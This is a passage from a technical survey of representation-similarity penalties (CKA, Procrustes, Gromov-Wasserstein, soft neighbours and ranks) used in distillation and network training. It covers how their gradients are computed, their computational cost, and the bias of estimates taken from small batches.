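| Outputs, Procrustes | 51.03 | 63.37 | 79.1 / 85.9 |
| CKA alone | 10.66 | 47.29 | 68.3 / 81.2 |
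| Procrustes alone | 11.94 | 56.31 | 68.3 / 81.2 |

When the objective included both labels and outputs, Procrustes was best on every task. Without the labels, CKA was better than Procrustes on all three. The theory doesn't explain this reversal, so it is hard to attribute the gains to the geometry alone. Some of the gaps are also small. On RTE, which has 277 validation questions, Procrustes led CKA by only three questions with the full objective. The significance tests compared each student with the one trained on labels, not Procrustes with CKA. The last two rows show that matching a middle layer cannot replace a task loss, whichever distance is used.

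Procrustes had a wider lead when every layer was matched, scoring 56.0 on CoLA and 68.2 on RTE. An earlier CKA method scored 50.2 and 63.0, and a linear projector scored 46.5 and 61.0. MiniLMv2, which matches relations inside the attention mechanism, scored higher than all three on RTE, with 69.2.

On larger models the choice of distance mattered much less. Bhattarai and colleagues distilled OPT-13B into a model with 1.3 billion parameters, matching only the last layers. They scored answers to instructions from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with reference answers. On Unnatural Instructions, one of three test sets, Procrustes scored 17.59, Gram distance 17.60 and CKA 17.57, while MiniLLM, which matches only outputs, scored 15.50. Any of the three penalties, including the one with the weakest guarantees, gave most of the improvement over MiniLLM. Across all three sets, Procrustes and CKA never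 differed by more than 0.11. The researchers call such differences statistically significant, but their five random seeds varied only the sampling of answers, so the reported spread excludes variation between training runs.

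## How is the gradient computed when the distance contains a search or a ranking?

Gradient descent lowers a penalty using its derivatives with respect to the student's activations. Backpropagation uses these to compute the gradient for the weights. Ordinary calculus is enough when the distance is built from sums and products. But Procrustes distance requires a search for the best rotation, Gromov-Wasserstein distance requires a search for the best matching, and neighbourhood overlap depends on which points are the nearest $k$. A search usually adds little difficulty, because the program can hold its result fixed while it differentiates the rest. A hard selection, such as choosing the nearest $k$ points, has no useful gradient, so researchers replace it with a smooth approximation.

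### Linear CKA

CKA contains no search. Write $\hat K$ for a centred Gram matrix divided by its norm, so that the similarity is $c=\langle\hat K_R,\hat K_S\rangle$. A small change $dK_S$ in the student's Gram matrix changes the numerator of CKA by $\langle\tilde K_R,dK_S\rangle$ and the norm $\lVert\tilde K_S\rVert_F$ by $\langle\hat K_S,dK_S\rangle$. The quotient rule combines the two, and because $K_S=SS^\top$, the chain rule multiplies the result by $2S$:

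$$\nabla_S(1-c)=-\frac{2}{\lVert\tilde K_S\rVert_F}\left(\hat K_R-c\,\hat K_S\right)S$$

Training moves the activations against this gradient. The term $\hat K_R S$ pulls each input's vector toward the vectors of inputs that the reference model represents as similar, and away from those it represents as dissimilar. On its own, this term would also make the activations grow, which does not improve CKA because CKA does not depend on overall scale. The term $-c\,\hat K_S S$ cancels this growth exactly to first order, since the inner product of the whole gradient with $S$ is zero.

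Student B from the earlier example, which doubles the first coordinate of the reference's triangle, shows the effect of the correction. If we leave out the common factor in front, the pull on its first point, (2, 0), is (1.26, 0.32), which on its own would stretch the long axis further. Adding the correction, (−1.66, −0.42), gives (−0.40, −0.10), so the point moves inward. The second point, (0, 1), moves outward by (0.42, 0.42), and the triangle becomes less stretched.

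Making the student's activations ten times larger leaves the penalty unchanged but makes the gradient with respect to them ten times smaller. Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025), in *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*, avoid this imbalance between inputs by scaling every activation vector to length 1 before computing CKA. Backpropagating through this scaling removes the part of the gradient that points along each vector.

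### Why the reference needs no gradient

CKA is symmetric, so exchanging $R$ and $S$ in the formula gives a gradient for the reference's activations. Training doesn't use this gradient, because the student's weights have no effect on a frozen reference. This is also true when the reference is an earlier copy of the student, since the copy has its own weights. If the reference were also trained on the penalty, the two networks could lower it without the student learning anything useful. For example, both could shrink their activations to zero under squared pointwise error.

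A frozen reference also saves memory and time. The program need not store the reference's intermediate activations for backpropagation, and it can compute the target for each input once and reuse it. In *EdgePoint2*, Yao, He and colleagues (2025) reused targets this way when they trained small networks to describe distinctive points in a photograph, so that a robot can recognise the same points in another photograph. They ran the teacher once on each image and stored 512 vectors of 128 numbers. They then trained the student on four versions of the image, three with altered colours and perspective, using the stored vectors as the target for all four.

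This works because a point's description should stay the same when the lighting or viewpoint changes. If the target should instead change with each random alteration, the reference model has to run again every time. Caching a Gram matrix is less useful than caching activations because the matrix is valid for only one batch.

### Procrustes distance and the envelope theorem

Procrustes distance depends on the student's activations in two ways: directly, and through the best rotation $Q^*$, which changes as the student changes. Differentiating the second dependence looks difficult, but it contributes nothing. This is a case of the envelope theorem, which Xie, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *A Fast Proximal Point Method for Computing Exact Wasserstein Distance*, state for a general minimisation. Let $V(\theta)$ be the minimum of $f(x,\theta)$ over $x$, under a constraint that does not involve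 $\theta$, and let $x^*$ be the minimiser. If $V$ is differentiable, then

$$\frac{dV}{d\theta}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\frac{dx^*}{d\theta}}_{=\,0}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\bigg|_{x=x^*}$$

The first term is zero because $x^*$ is already the best choice. Any small movement that respects the constraint, including the one that a change in $\theta$ causes, leaves $f$ unchanged to first order.

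For Procrustes distance, $x$ is the rotation and $\theta$ stands for the student's activations. The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition $R^\top S=U\Sigma V^\top$.
2. Set the rotation to $Q^*=VU^\top$ and treat it as a constant.
3. Differentiate $\lVert SQ^*-R\rVert_F^2$ with respect to $S$ alone.

The result is

$$\nabla_S\,d_P^2=2\,(S-RQ^{*\top})$$

This is the gradient of a squared pointwise error whose target is the reference turned to face the student.

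The best rotation for student B turns the reference by about 9.5 degrees, which gives the targets in the table. The last column shows the student after one gradient descent step of size 0.25, which moves each point halfway to its target.

| Student B | Target | Gradient | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0.99, −0.16) | (2.03, 0.33) | (1.49, −0.08) |
| (0, 1) | (0.16, 0.99) | (−0.33, 0.03) | (0.08, 0.99) |
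| (−2, −1) | (−1.15, −0.82) | (−1.70, −0.36) | (−1.58, −0.91) |

The squared distance falls from 1.83 to 0.46, a quarter of its starting value. The best rotation does not change in this idealised step, but in a real network the points depend on shared weights and can't move independently, so the program solves for the rotation again at every step.

Moving B's first point from (2, 0) to (2.01, 0) raises the squared distance by 0.0204 whether the program solves for the rotation again or keeps the old one, which confirms that nothing is missing from the gradient. Differentiating through the decomposition would give the same answer in exact arithmetic. However, the derivatives of singular vectors involve division by the differences between squared singular values, so rounding errors grow when two of the values are nearly equal.

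The best rotation is unique when all the singular values of $R^\top S$ are above zero, even if some are equal. When any is zero, which always happens if the batch has fewer inputs than the layer has neurons, several rotations fit equally well. This is often harmless, because these rotations usually differ only in directions that the reference does not use and so give the same target.

The distance has a kink, and no single gradient, when the student has collapsed so that its three points lie on a line through the origin. The reference's triangle and its reflection across that line then fit equally well, so there are two possible targets. Training can still proceed with either one. A small enough step lowers the error under the chosen rotation, and solving for the rotation again cannot raise it.

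*EdgePoint2* solves for the rotation first and then backpropagates. The student's vectors have 32, 48 or 64 dimensions and the teacher's have 128, so the method must first compress the teacher's. It selects exactly as many points as the student has dimensions, because that many points always fit into the smaller space with every inner product unchanged.

### Gromov-Wasserstein distance

Here the search is for the matching $T$, also called a coupling. Once the solver has found $T$, the program can hold it fixed and differentiate with respect to each distance within the student:

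$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{GW}}{\partial D^S_{jl}}=\frac{2}{n^2}\left(D^S_{jl}-\bar D_{jl}\right),\qquad \bar D_{jl}=n^2\sum_{i,k}D^R_{ik}\,T_{ij}\,T_{kl}$$

The target $\bar D_{jl}$ is a weighted average of distances in the reference, with the most weight on the pairs that $T$ matches to $j$ and $l$. For student B, the targets for the sides of length 2.24, 4.12 and 2.83 are 1.41, 2.24 and 2.24, respectively.

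Finding the best $T$ is much harder than finding the best rotation. The exact problem is NP-hard, as Wang and Goldfeld (2023), in *Neural Entropic Optimal Transport and Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment*, point out, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. The usual remedy is entropic regularisation, which Bunne and colleagues also use:

$$\mathrm{GW}_\varepsilon=\min_T\;\mathcal E(T)-\varepsilon H(T),\qquad H(T)=-\sum_{ij}T_{ij}(\log T_{ij}-1)$$

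$\mathcal E(T)$ is the original sum of squared differences. The entropy $H$ is larger when the matching spreads its weight over many pairs, so a larger $\varepsilon$ gives a softer matching. The solver repeatedly replaces the problem with a simpler approximation and solves that with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of a table until both have the required sums.

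Bunne and colleagues do not backpropagate through these iterations, citing the envelope theorem. Xie and colleagues also avoid doing so for ordinary optimal transport, a simpler problem in which both sets of points lie in one space and matches are penalised by the distance between the points. They do this because it is faster and because errors tend to grow when a program differentiates a quantity it has computed only approximately.

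This argument requires the solver to have converged, because the term that the theorem removes is zero only at an optimum. For Gromov-Wasserstein distance, the solver may stop at a matching that is only locally best. The gradient is then correct for the distance given by that matching, which may not be the true minimum.

Xie and colleagues add that the inner search and the outer loss must minimise the same quantity. The popular Sinkhorn distance doesn't meet this condition, because its matching minimises the cost plus an entropy term, while the final distance includes only the cost. The matching is therefore not optimal for the cost alone, and a gradient that treats it as fixed is missing a term. Xie and colleagues instead use a solver that converges to the exact, unregularised matching, which makes the two objectives equal.

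The loss of Bunne and colleagues, as defined, satisfies the condition because $\mathrm{GW}_\varepsilon$ includes the entropy. Their implementation departs from it slightly, because for numerical stability it normalises the distances while solving for $T$ and then computes the loss from the original distances. If normalising means dividing each distance table by one number, expanding the square shows that the solver still solves the original problem, but with a different $\varepsilon$. The envelope argument then fails only because the solver and the loss weight the entropy differently.

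The same problem can arise with rotations. *CLIDD* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2026) chooses the rotation that minimises squared error, which for vectors of length 1 also minimises the sum of $1-\cos$ over the points. But its loss is the sum of $(1-\cos)^2$, which penalises a few large errors more heavily, so an exact gradient would need to include the change in the rotation. Without that term, solving for the rotation again after a step could raise the loss. Even so, a model with 4,252 parameters, trained mainly on this penalty, matched the precision of SuperPoint, a network about 300 times larger.

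The choice of $\varepsilon$ probably matters more than these small errors in the gradient. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the matching becomes uniform and every target $\bar D_{jl}$ becomes the same average. In the example, all three sides of the student's triangle would have a target of 1.31, and the penalty would push the triangle toward an equilateral one whatever the reference's shape. Xie and colleagues found a related distortion when they trained image generators with the Sinkhorn distance. The generated data shrank toward the average, and a generator of handwritten digits failed to cover 2, 4, 5 and 6. But a very small $\varepsilon$ makes the Sinkhorn algorithm slow. In one of their tests, it had not converged after 2,000 iterations at $\varepsilon=0.0001$.

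Regularisation also makes $\mathrm{GW}_\varepsilon$ nonzero even when the two distance tables are identical. Bunne and colleagues therefore double the $\mathrm{GW}_\varepsilon$ between the reference and the student, then subtract the $\mathrm{GW}_\varepsilon$ between the reference and itself and the $\mathrm{GW}_\varepsilon$ between the student and itself. The student's self-comparison also depends on its activations, so it needs its own matching and gradient.

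### Nearest neighbours

Neighbourhood overlap changes only in jumps, so the envelope theorem does not help. The overlap's gradient is zero between jumps and undefined at them.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, needed a gradient for the opposite purpose, to drive a network's representations away from their starting point while keeping its outputs nearly the same. They replaced the yes-or-no membership of point $b$ in the neighbourhood of point $a$ with

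$$S_{ab}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_a-d_{ab}}{w}\right)$$

where $d_{ab}$ is the squared distance between the points, $r_a$ is the squared distance from $a$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1. They set the width $w$ to 5% of the median $r_a$ in the original network. For a typical point, the $k$-th neighbour then has a membership of 0.5, and a point whose squared distance is 10% greater has 0.12. At 50% greater the membership is below 0.0001, and so is its response to small movements. The penalty therefore acts mainly on points near the edge of the neighbourhood. It can't bring in a neighbour that starts far outside.

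Huang and colleagues treat $r_a$ as a constant when they differentiate, although it too depends on the activations. This makes the gradient approximate, because $r_a$ is not found by minimising the same loss. Part of each step can stretch or shrink all the distances together, which does not change which neighbours are nearest. The exact overlap still fell as they optimised the smooth version, including on images not used in the optimisation, so the approximation was good enough for their purpose.

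The same experiment contained a second hard choice. The researchers wanted to lower the highest similarity between any of 13 layers in one network and any of 13 in the other. The gradient of a maximum comes from a single pair of layers and jumps when another pair takes over. They used a smooth substitute:

$$\frac1\beta\log\sum_{i,j}\exp(\beta\,m_{ij}),\qquad\beta=30$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the similarity of layers $i$ and $j$. Its gradient is a weighted average over all 169 pairs, in which a pair 0.1 below the highest has about 5% of the top pair's weight. The substitute can exceed the true maximum by up to 0.17, when all the pairs are equally similar, so Huang and colleagues reported the true maximum.

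Subramaniam and colleagues use a different relaxation, which they call differentiable mutual nearest neighbours. They replace a network's layers with layers of another type, training the new ones to match the original's activations. For each input $i$, they take the $k$ nearest other inputs and turn the similarities into probabilities with a softmax. This gives a distribution $P_i$ in the reference and $Q_i$ in the student, and the penalty is the average KL divergence of $Q_i$ from $P_i$. If both distributions cover the same $k$ inputs, the derivative with respect to the student's similarity to input $j$ is simply

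$$\frac{Q_{ij}-P_{ij}}{\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. The student moves closer to neighbours that have too little probability and away from those that have too much. The triplet loss built from human judgements works the same way with three pairs of items, and needs no relaxation because it never selects neighbours.

The formula in *Network of Theseus* smooths the weights but still selects the $k$ neighbours with a hard cutoff. An input outside the student's $k$ nearest has a probability of exactly zero, so the KL divergence is infinite if that input is among the reference's $k$ nearest. An implementation therefore needs a small minimum probability, one set of neighbours for both networks, or a smooth selection rule, which the paper permits. With the paper's softmax, the weights become equal as $\tau$ grows large, and the single nearest neighbour gets all the weight as $\tau$ approaches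 zero. The paper mistakenly states that the weights become equal as $\tau$ approaches zero.

The method trains a network nearly as well as CKA does. When Subramaniam and colleagues converted an image classifier to a different architecture, the new network was 60.3% accurate with the neighbour penalty and 62.1% with CKA.

### Ranks

Rank correlation poses a similar problem. It compares the order of the distances in two networks and ignores their sizes. The rank of a distance is one plus the number of smaller distances, so it is a sum of yes-or-no comparisons:

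$$\mathrm{rank}(d_a)=1+\sum_{b\ne a}\mathbf 1[d_b<d_a]\;\approx\;1+\sum_{b\ne a}\sigma\!\left(\frac{d_a-d_b}{w}\right)$$

Replacing each comparison with a sigmoid makes the ranks change smoothly, so the ordinary correlation between the two networks' values for these soft ranks has a gradient. The same replacement would give the Triplet Similarity Index a gradient, since it also counts comparisons.

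When the width $w$ is very small, only nearly tied distances produce a gradient. As $w$ grows, the sigmoids approach straight lines, the soft ranks approach a linear function of the distances, and the penalty approaches an ordinary correlation, which is sensitive to the size of the distances. A larger $w$ therefore makes the gradient easier to use but weakens the invariance that makes ranks attractive.

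### Cost

The table gives the approximate number of arithmetic operations for one layer and one batch of $n$ inputs, when both networks have $d$ neurons in that layer. It leaves out constant factors and the operations needed to run the networks.

| Penalty | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Squared pointwise error | $nd$ |
| Linear CKA | $n^2d$ or $nd^2$ |
| Procrustes distance | $nd^2+d^3$, or $n^2d+n^3$ when $n<d$ |
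| Soft neighbourhoods | $n^2d$ |
| Soft ranks, comparing every pair of distances | $n^2d+n^4$ |
| Entropic Gromov-Wasserstein distance | $n^2d$, plus up to $n^3$ per solver iteration |

CKA can be computed from an inputs-by-inputs table or a neurons-by-neurons table, whichever is smaller, because the inner product of the centred Gram matrices equals $\lVert\tilde S^\top\tilde R\rVert_F^2$, where the tildes mark centred activations. Procrustes distance allows a similar reduction in arithmetic. With 128 inputs and 1,024 neurons, decomposing the full neurons-by-neurons table for Procrustes distance takes about 70 times as much arithmetic as CKA. If the program first expresses each network's activations in the 128 dimensions they span, the two take the same order of magnitude of arithmetic.

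A singular value decomposition is slower than matrix multiplication for the same number of operations because it is harder to run in parallel. In *EdgePoint2*, Yao and colleagues attribute training times of three to four hours to it, even though their student's vectors have at most 64 dimensions. They solve for a separate rotation for every altered version of every image. In *CLIDD*, they speed up training by compressing the teacher's vectors once per batch instead. This compression loses information because the batch contains more points than the student's vectors have dimensions.

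Soft ranks take a lot of computation if the program compares distances directly. A batch of 128 inputs has 8,128 distances and about 33 million pairs of distances, although methods based on sorting can avoid most of these comparisons. For Gromov-Wasserstein distance, Wang and Goldfeld describe solvers that reduce the computation per iteration from $n^3$ to $n^2$ when the distance tables have a simple enough structure. Their own method trains a neural network to estimate the matching from small batches, so the computation per step depends on the batch size rather than the dataset size. This would matter most for a penalty that has to match two whole datasets without known pairs.

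When a penalty needs only a table of distances, running the network can take longer than computing the penalty. Huang and colleagues varied the number of images in their neighbourhood experiment and found that the time per step grew roughly in proportion to that number, although the table of distances grows with the square of it.

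## Can the penalty be estimated from small batches?

Embedding geometry is a property of the whole dataset, but each training step uses only one batch. This makes little difference for squared pointwise error and cosine distance. Both are averages over single inputs, so a random batch gives an unbiased estimate, one whose expected value equals the average over the full dataset. Penalties on relations depend on pairs of inputs. A batch of 256 inputs has 32,640 pairs and a dataset of 50,000 has about 1.25 billion, so one pass through the dataset in batches of 256 covers only about 0.5% of the pairs.

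A random sample of pairs can estimate the distance penalty of McClure and Kriegeskorte even if it leaves out most of them, because the penalty is an average over pairs. To save computation, they sampled 500 pairs from each batch of 100 handwritten digits and 406 from each batch of 128 CIFAR-100 images. An image that appears in none of the sampled pairs gets no gradient from the penalty at that step, but this rarely happens with 406 pairs because each image appears in about six on average.

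CKA is harder to estimate because it is a ratio, and because its usual estimate includes comparisons of inputs with themselves.

### HSIC and its upward bias

CKA combines three values of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of how strongly two sets of variables depend on each other. Let $k_R(u,u')$ be the inner product of the reference's activation vectors for inputs $u$ and $u'$, after subtracting the dataset's mean vector from each, and define $k_S$ in the same way for the student. Then

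$$\mathrm{HSIC}(R,S)=\mathbb E_{u,u'}\big[k_R(u,u')\,k_S(u,u')\big],\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(R,S)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(R,R)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(S,S)}}$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are independent random inputs. HSIC is large when the pairs that one network represents as similar are also similar in the other. In this linear form it equals the sum of the squared covariances between every reference neuron and every student neuron, so it is zero only when no neuron in one network is linearly correlated with any neuron in the other.

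The plain estimate averages the product over all $n^2$ entries of the two centred Gram matrices. In the $n$ diagonal entries, $u$ and $u'$ are the same input, so both factors are squared lengths and their product is positive whether or not the networks agree. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) traces the bias to these entries, whose contribution shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

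### A score of 0.75 for unrelated representations

The bias can be very large. Suppose two networks each have $p$ neurons, and every activation is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, so the networks have nothing in common. Each diagonal entry of a Gram matrix is a sum of $p$ squares and is close to $p$. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of $p$ products with random signs, so its mean is zero and its variance is $p$. When we multiply the two Gram matrices entry by entry, the off-diagonal products roughly cancel but the diagonal ones add up. Leaving out the centring, which changes little,

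$$\langle K_R,K_S\rangle\approx np^2,\qquad \lVert K_R\rVert_F^2\approx\lVert K_S\rVert_F^2\approx np^2+n^2p,\qquad \mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{np^2}{np^2+n^2p}=\frac{p}{n+p}$$

When the true value is zero, plain CKA with 768 neurons is about 0.75 on a batch of 256 inputs and about 0.03 on 25,000.

There is also a geometric explanation. A few random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to one another and nearly equal in length, so any two such sets have almost the same shape, even if they come from unrelated networks. This affects Procrustes distance too, because a rotation can map one set almost exactly onto the other.

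*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compares a random matrix of 1,024 features with random matrices of 10 to 250,000 features, all with 1,024 inputs. Plain CKA is about 0.07 for the narrowest matrix and 0.71 for the widest, according to an approximation the paper cites. The paper also compares two image classifiers with magnetic recordings of brain activity. Shuffling which recording belonged to which image did not lower plain CKA.

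Real activations are usually less evenly spread than in this example. The relevant number is not the count of neurons but the effective number of directions in which the activations vary,

$$\gamma=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. The same derivation then gives a score of $\gamma/(n+\gamma)$ for unrelated networks with equal $\gamma$. If a layer of 768 neurons varies in only about 20 directions, plain CKA on 256 inputs is about 0.07 by chance.

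### Removing the self-comparisons

The standard correction sets the diagonals to zero. Write $K^\circ$ and $L^\circ$ for the uncentred Gram matrices of the two networks with zeros on the diagonal, and $\mathbf 1$ for a vector of ones. The unbiased estimate, which Song and colleagues derived, is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_1=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(K^\circ L^\circ)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top K^\circ\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top L^\circ\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top K^\circ L^\circ\mathbf 1\right]$$

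The first term adds up the products over pairs of different inputs. The other two do the centring without using any input twice in the same product. The formula needs at least four inputs. Putting $\mathrm{HSIC}_1$ into the CKA ratio gives "debiased" CKA, which can range from −1 to 1. In the tests by Murphy and colleagues, debiased CKA stayed near zero for random and shuffled data.

The correction removes HSIC's bias but not its noise. For unrelated Gaussian representations, debiased CKA typically differs from zero by about $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$, which is 0.006 for 256 inputs but 0.22 for 8. *AnchorRep* (2026), a defence that uses CKA to push a language model's representations away from another model's, computes the loss on only about 8 to 16 prompts, with 2,560 to 5,120 features. With so few prompts and so many features, plain CKA would exceed 0.99 by chance if the activations were independent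 Gaussians.

Researchers who only want to measure similarity can average each HSIC over many batches before taking the ratio, as *Teaching Matters* (2022) does. *Objectives Matter* (2023) used this method and found no noticeable difference between batch sizes of 32 and 1,024. That result does not apply to a training loss that takes the ratio within each batch.

### Bias in the score and bias in the gradient

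The gradient of the penalty, averaged over random batches, equals the gradient of the average penalty. Bias in the score therefore biases the gradient only when the bias changes with the student's weights. A bias that adds the same amount to every score has no effect on the gradient.

The bias of plain CKA does. For unrelated networks with different effective dimensions, the chance score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_R}{n+\gamma_R}\cdot\frac{\gamma_S}{n+\gamma_S}}$$

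If the reference varies in 768 directions and the batch has 256 inputs, a student that varies in 20 directions gets a plain CKA score of about 0.23 by chance. The student can raise this score to 0.75 by spreading its activity over 768 directions, without learning anything about which inputs the reference represents as similar. Plain CKA therefore rewards the student partly for making all inputs equally dissimilar.

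When the reference is a brain, recording only some of its neurons causes a different bias. Chun and colleagues show that this makes debiased CKA too low, even with many inputs. By their formula, two perfectly aligned populations, each with an effective dimension of 300, would score about 0.40 if an experimenter recorded 200 neurons from each. But if only the reference is incomplete, the error is roughly a constant factor that does not depend on the student, so it shrinks the gradient without changing its direction, as a lower λ would.

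Even a constant bias in the score can matter when another part of training uses it. Subramaniam and colleagues tested an automatic schedule that ends a stage of training once $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ falls below 0.01, and an inflated score would end the stage too early. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026), which trains a low-precision language model to match the original, divides the CKA penalty by its current value when setting its weight. An inflated score lowers that value and so increases the penalty's weight.

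### Why CKA has no unbiased estimator

Estimating CKA from unbiased HSIC estimates still gives a biased result, because division and square roots do not preserve unbiasedness. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove that no estimator of CKA or squared Procrustes distance is unbiased across all problems.

In the proof, every neuron in one system responds to inputs in pattern A. In the other system, a share $s$ of the neurons responds in pattern A and the rest in an unrelated pattern B. The true CKA is $s/\sqrt{s^2+(1-s)^2}$ and the squared Procrustes distance is $2-2\sqrt s$. When an experimenter samples $N$ neurons from the second system, the probability of finding any given number of A neurons is a polynomial in $s$. The expected value of any estimator is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so it is also a polynomial. Neither the CKA nor the squared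 Procrustes distance is a polynomial in $s$, so no estimator of either can be unbiased across a range of $s$, however narrow.

This argument relies on sampling neurons, whereas fine-tuning uses every neuron and samples only inputs. The argument still works for CKA. Suppose the reference has one neuron, active on a share $q$ of the inputs, and the student has one neuron, active on those inputs and enough others to make up half of all inputs. CKA is then $q/(1-q)$. The expected value of any estimate from $n$ random inputs is a polynomial in $q$, and $q/(1-q)$ is not, so no such estimate is unbiased for every $q$.

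The theorem rules out an unbiased estimator, but the remaining bias can be small. In simulations with 200 inputs, Chun and colleagues averaged 500 estimates of each HSIC before taking the ratio, which reduces the bias. This barely changed the result except when they sampled very few neurons.

Xiong and colleagues study a measure that avoids the ratio, the centred kernel distance (CKD):

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\mathrm{HSIC}(R,R)+\mathrm{HSIC}(S,S)-2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(R,S)$$

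Squared CKD is the average squared difference between the two networks' centred inner products, a version of the Gram distance for the whole dataset. It is a sum of three terms that can each be estimated without bias, so it has an unbiased estimator too. When the program reads every neuron, $\mathrm{HSIC}_1$ is enough for all three terms. When only some neurons are recorded, the estimator needs a further correction. The variance of the estimate shrinks as the numbers of inputs and neurons grow, at a rate that does not depend on the dimension of the input space. It also shrinks as the two representations become more similar.

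CKD has the disadvantage of depending on overall scale, which Saha and colleagues objected to in other Gram losses. Scaling each activation vector to length 1 first would remove this dependence. The estimate would stay unbiased because each vector is scaled without using the other inputs. Xiong and colleagues tested CKD as a measure on image networks and recordings from monkeys, but not as a training penalty. They do not claim that it is better than CKA.

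### Estimators compared in training

Subramaniam and colleagues made the most direct comparison of plain and debiased CKA as losses when they rebuilt GPT-2 Small block by block to match GPT-2 Large. Plain CKA between the untrained small blocks and the trained large ones started at 0.98, which left little to optimise, and training on it barely improved the final model. They traced the high score to large diagonal entries and switched to the debiased version. If they joined each text's 128 token vectors into one, as their description suggests, the smaller network had 98,304 features per text. Unrelated Gaussian representations of that size would score above 0.99 on 256 texts.

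In their other conversions, however, debiased CKA gave similar or worse results than plain CKA. They do not explain why, but the bias may have been smaller in those networks, leaving little to correct.

In *Diffusable Latents from Structure-Agnostic Distillation*, Ramanana Rahary, Dufour and colleagues (2026) used debiased CKA from the start. They trained an autoencoder to compress images, penalising mismatch between its codes and a frozen teacher, and then trained an image generator on the codes. Each relational penalty compared one averaged vector per image across the batch. The table gives the generator's Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the generated images, as a group, are from real ones, so lower is better.

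| Penalty | Image teacher, grid of codes | Image teacher, sequence of codes | Text teacher, grid of codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.52 | 26.49 | 9.52 |
| Debiased CKA | 7.06 | 18.13 | 10.41 |
| KL on soft neighbours | 6.51 | 17.87 | 8.51 |
| Cosine after a linear projector | 5.77 | 15.62 | 6.97 |

CKA helped with an image teacher but hurt with a text teacher, and it was the weakest penalty in every column. The researchers suggest that it is the strictest of the three because it pushes the student to reproduce the teacher's entire geometry. Estimation may also contribute. The cosine penalty averages over single images, so it has no batch bias, but the experiment did not vary the batch size or include plain CKA.

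### Larger batches and other remedies

A larger batch reduces bias and noise in the penalty estimate, but it does not always produce a better student. *Knowledge Distillation via Token-level Relationship Graph* (2023) reports that accuracy rose as the batch grew from 128 to 512 and fell at 1,024. *Discriminative and Consistent Representation Distillation* (2024) got its best results at 64, and *Rethinking Centered Kernel Alignment in Knowledge Distillation* (2024) at 12. These tests are hard to interpret because changing the batch size also changes the task gradient and, for a fixed number of passes through the data, the number of updates. A test that kept the task batch fixed and varied only the number of inputs in the penalty would be easier to interpret.

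Small batches are a more obvious problem for neighbourhood penalties, since an input's true neighbours may be absent. *Contrastive Neighborhood Alignment* (2022) found that batches of 128 or more worked about equally well on CIFAR-100, while smaller batches hurt on ImageNet. If ImageNet's 1,000 classes are equally common, the chance that a batch contains another image of a given image's class is less than one in four for a batch of 256 and about 64% for a batch of 1,024. Under the same assumption, the chance for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, is 72% with a batch of only 128.

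When several processors share a batch, the program can gather their activations before computing the penalty. Ramanana Rahary and colleagues split a batch of 256 images across 32 processors, with 8 images on each. Computing the penalty separately on each processor would compare 28 pairs per processor, or 896 in total, while gathering the activations first would compare 32,640. They do not report which method they used. Processing a large batch in pieces and adding up the gradients, a common way to save memory, lacks this benefit because it never compares inputs in different pieces.

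Storing activations is another way to compare more inputs. This works for a frozen reference, but the student's activations go out of date as its weights change. A running average has a similar problem. *Efficient Training on Very Large Corpora via Gramian Estimation* (2018) tracked tables of inner products during training and found that slower averaging reduced noise but left the estimates further off early in training.

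Token-level penalties do not need a large batch because they compare parts of a single input. *DINOv3* (2025), an image model, uses a penalty called Gram anchoring, which matches the inner products among an image's patches to those of an earlier checkpoint. An image with 256 patches has 32,640 pairs of patches, and the program uses all of them. *HERO* (2026), a model for microscope images of tissue, uses the same penalty.

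This changes the target as well as the estimate, because the penalty preserves relations within each image but does not directly constrain relations between images. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) adds that the penalty does not explicitly make patches consistent across two views of the same scene. In that study, anchoring to a checkpoint from a different training method clearly improved matching between views in a smaller model, but not consistently in a larger one.

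## Must a network change its behaviour to change its geometry?

Even a perfectly estimated penalty would reduce task performance if no setting of the student's weights could both do the task well and match the reference. In principle, a network with enough spare neurons can avoid this conflict, because many weight settings compute the same function with different geometries.

The simplest way to change a network's geometry without changing its behaviour is to rescale a neuron. Many networks use the ReLU function, which returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. If we double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, the neuron's values before and after the ReLU double, but the network's output stays the same for every input. Student B differs from the reference in this way, because its first coordinate is doubled, so a network can acquire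 B's distortion without changing its behaviour.

### Searching with the outputs held fixed

Huang and colleagues developed a method, Hessian null space continuation, that searches for such networks near a trained one. It starts from the trained weights $\theta_0$ and measures how far a changed network's outputs depart from the original's:

$$L(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_x\lVert f_\theta(x)-f_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2$$

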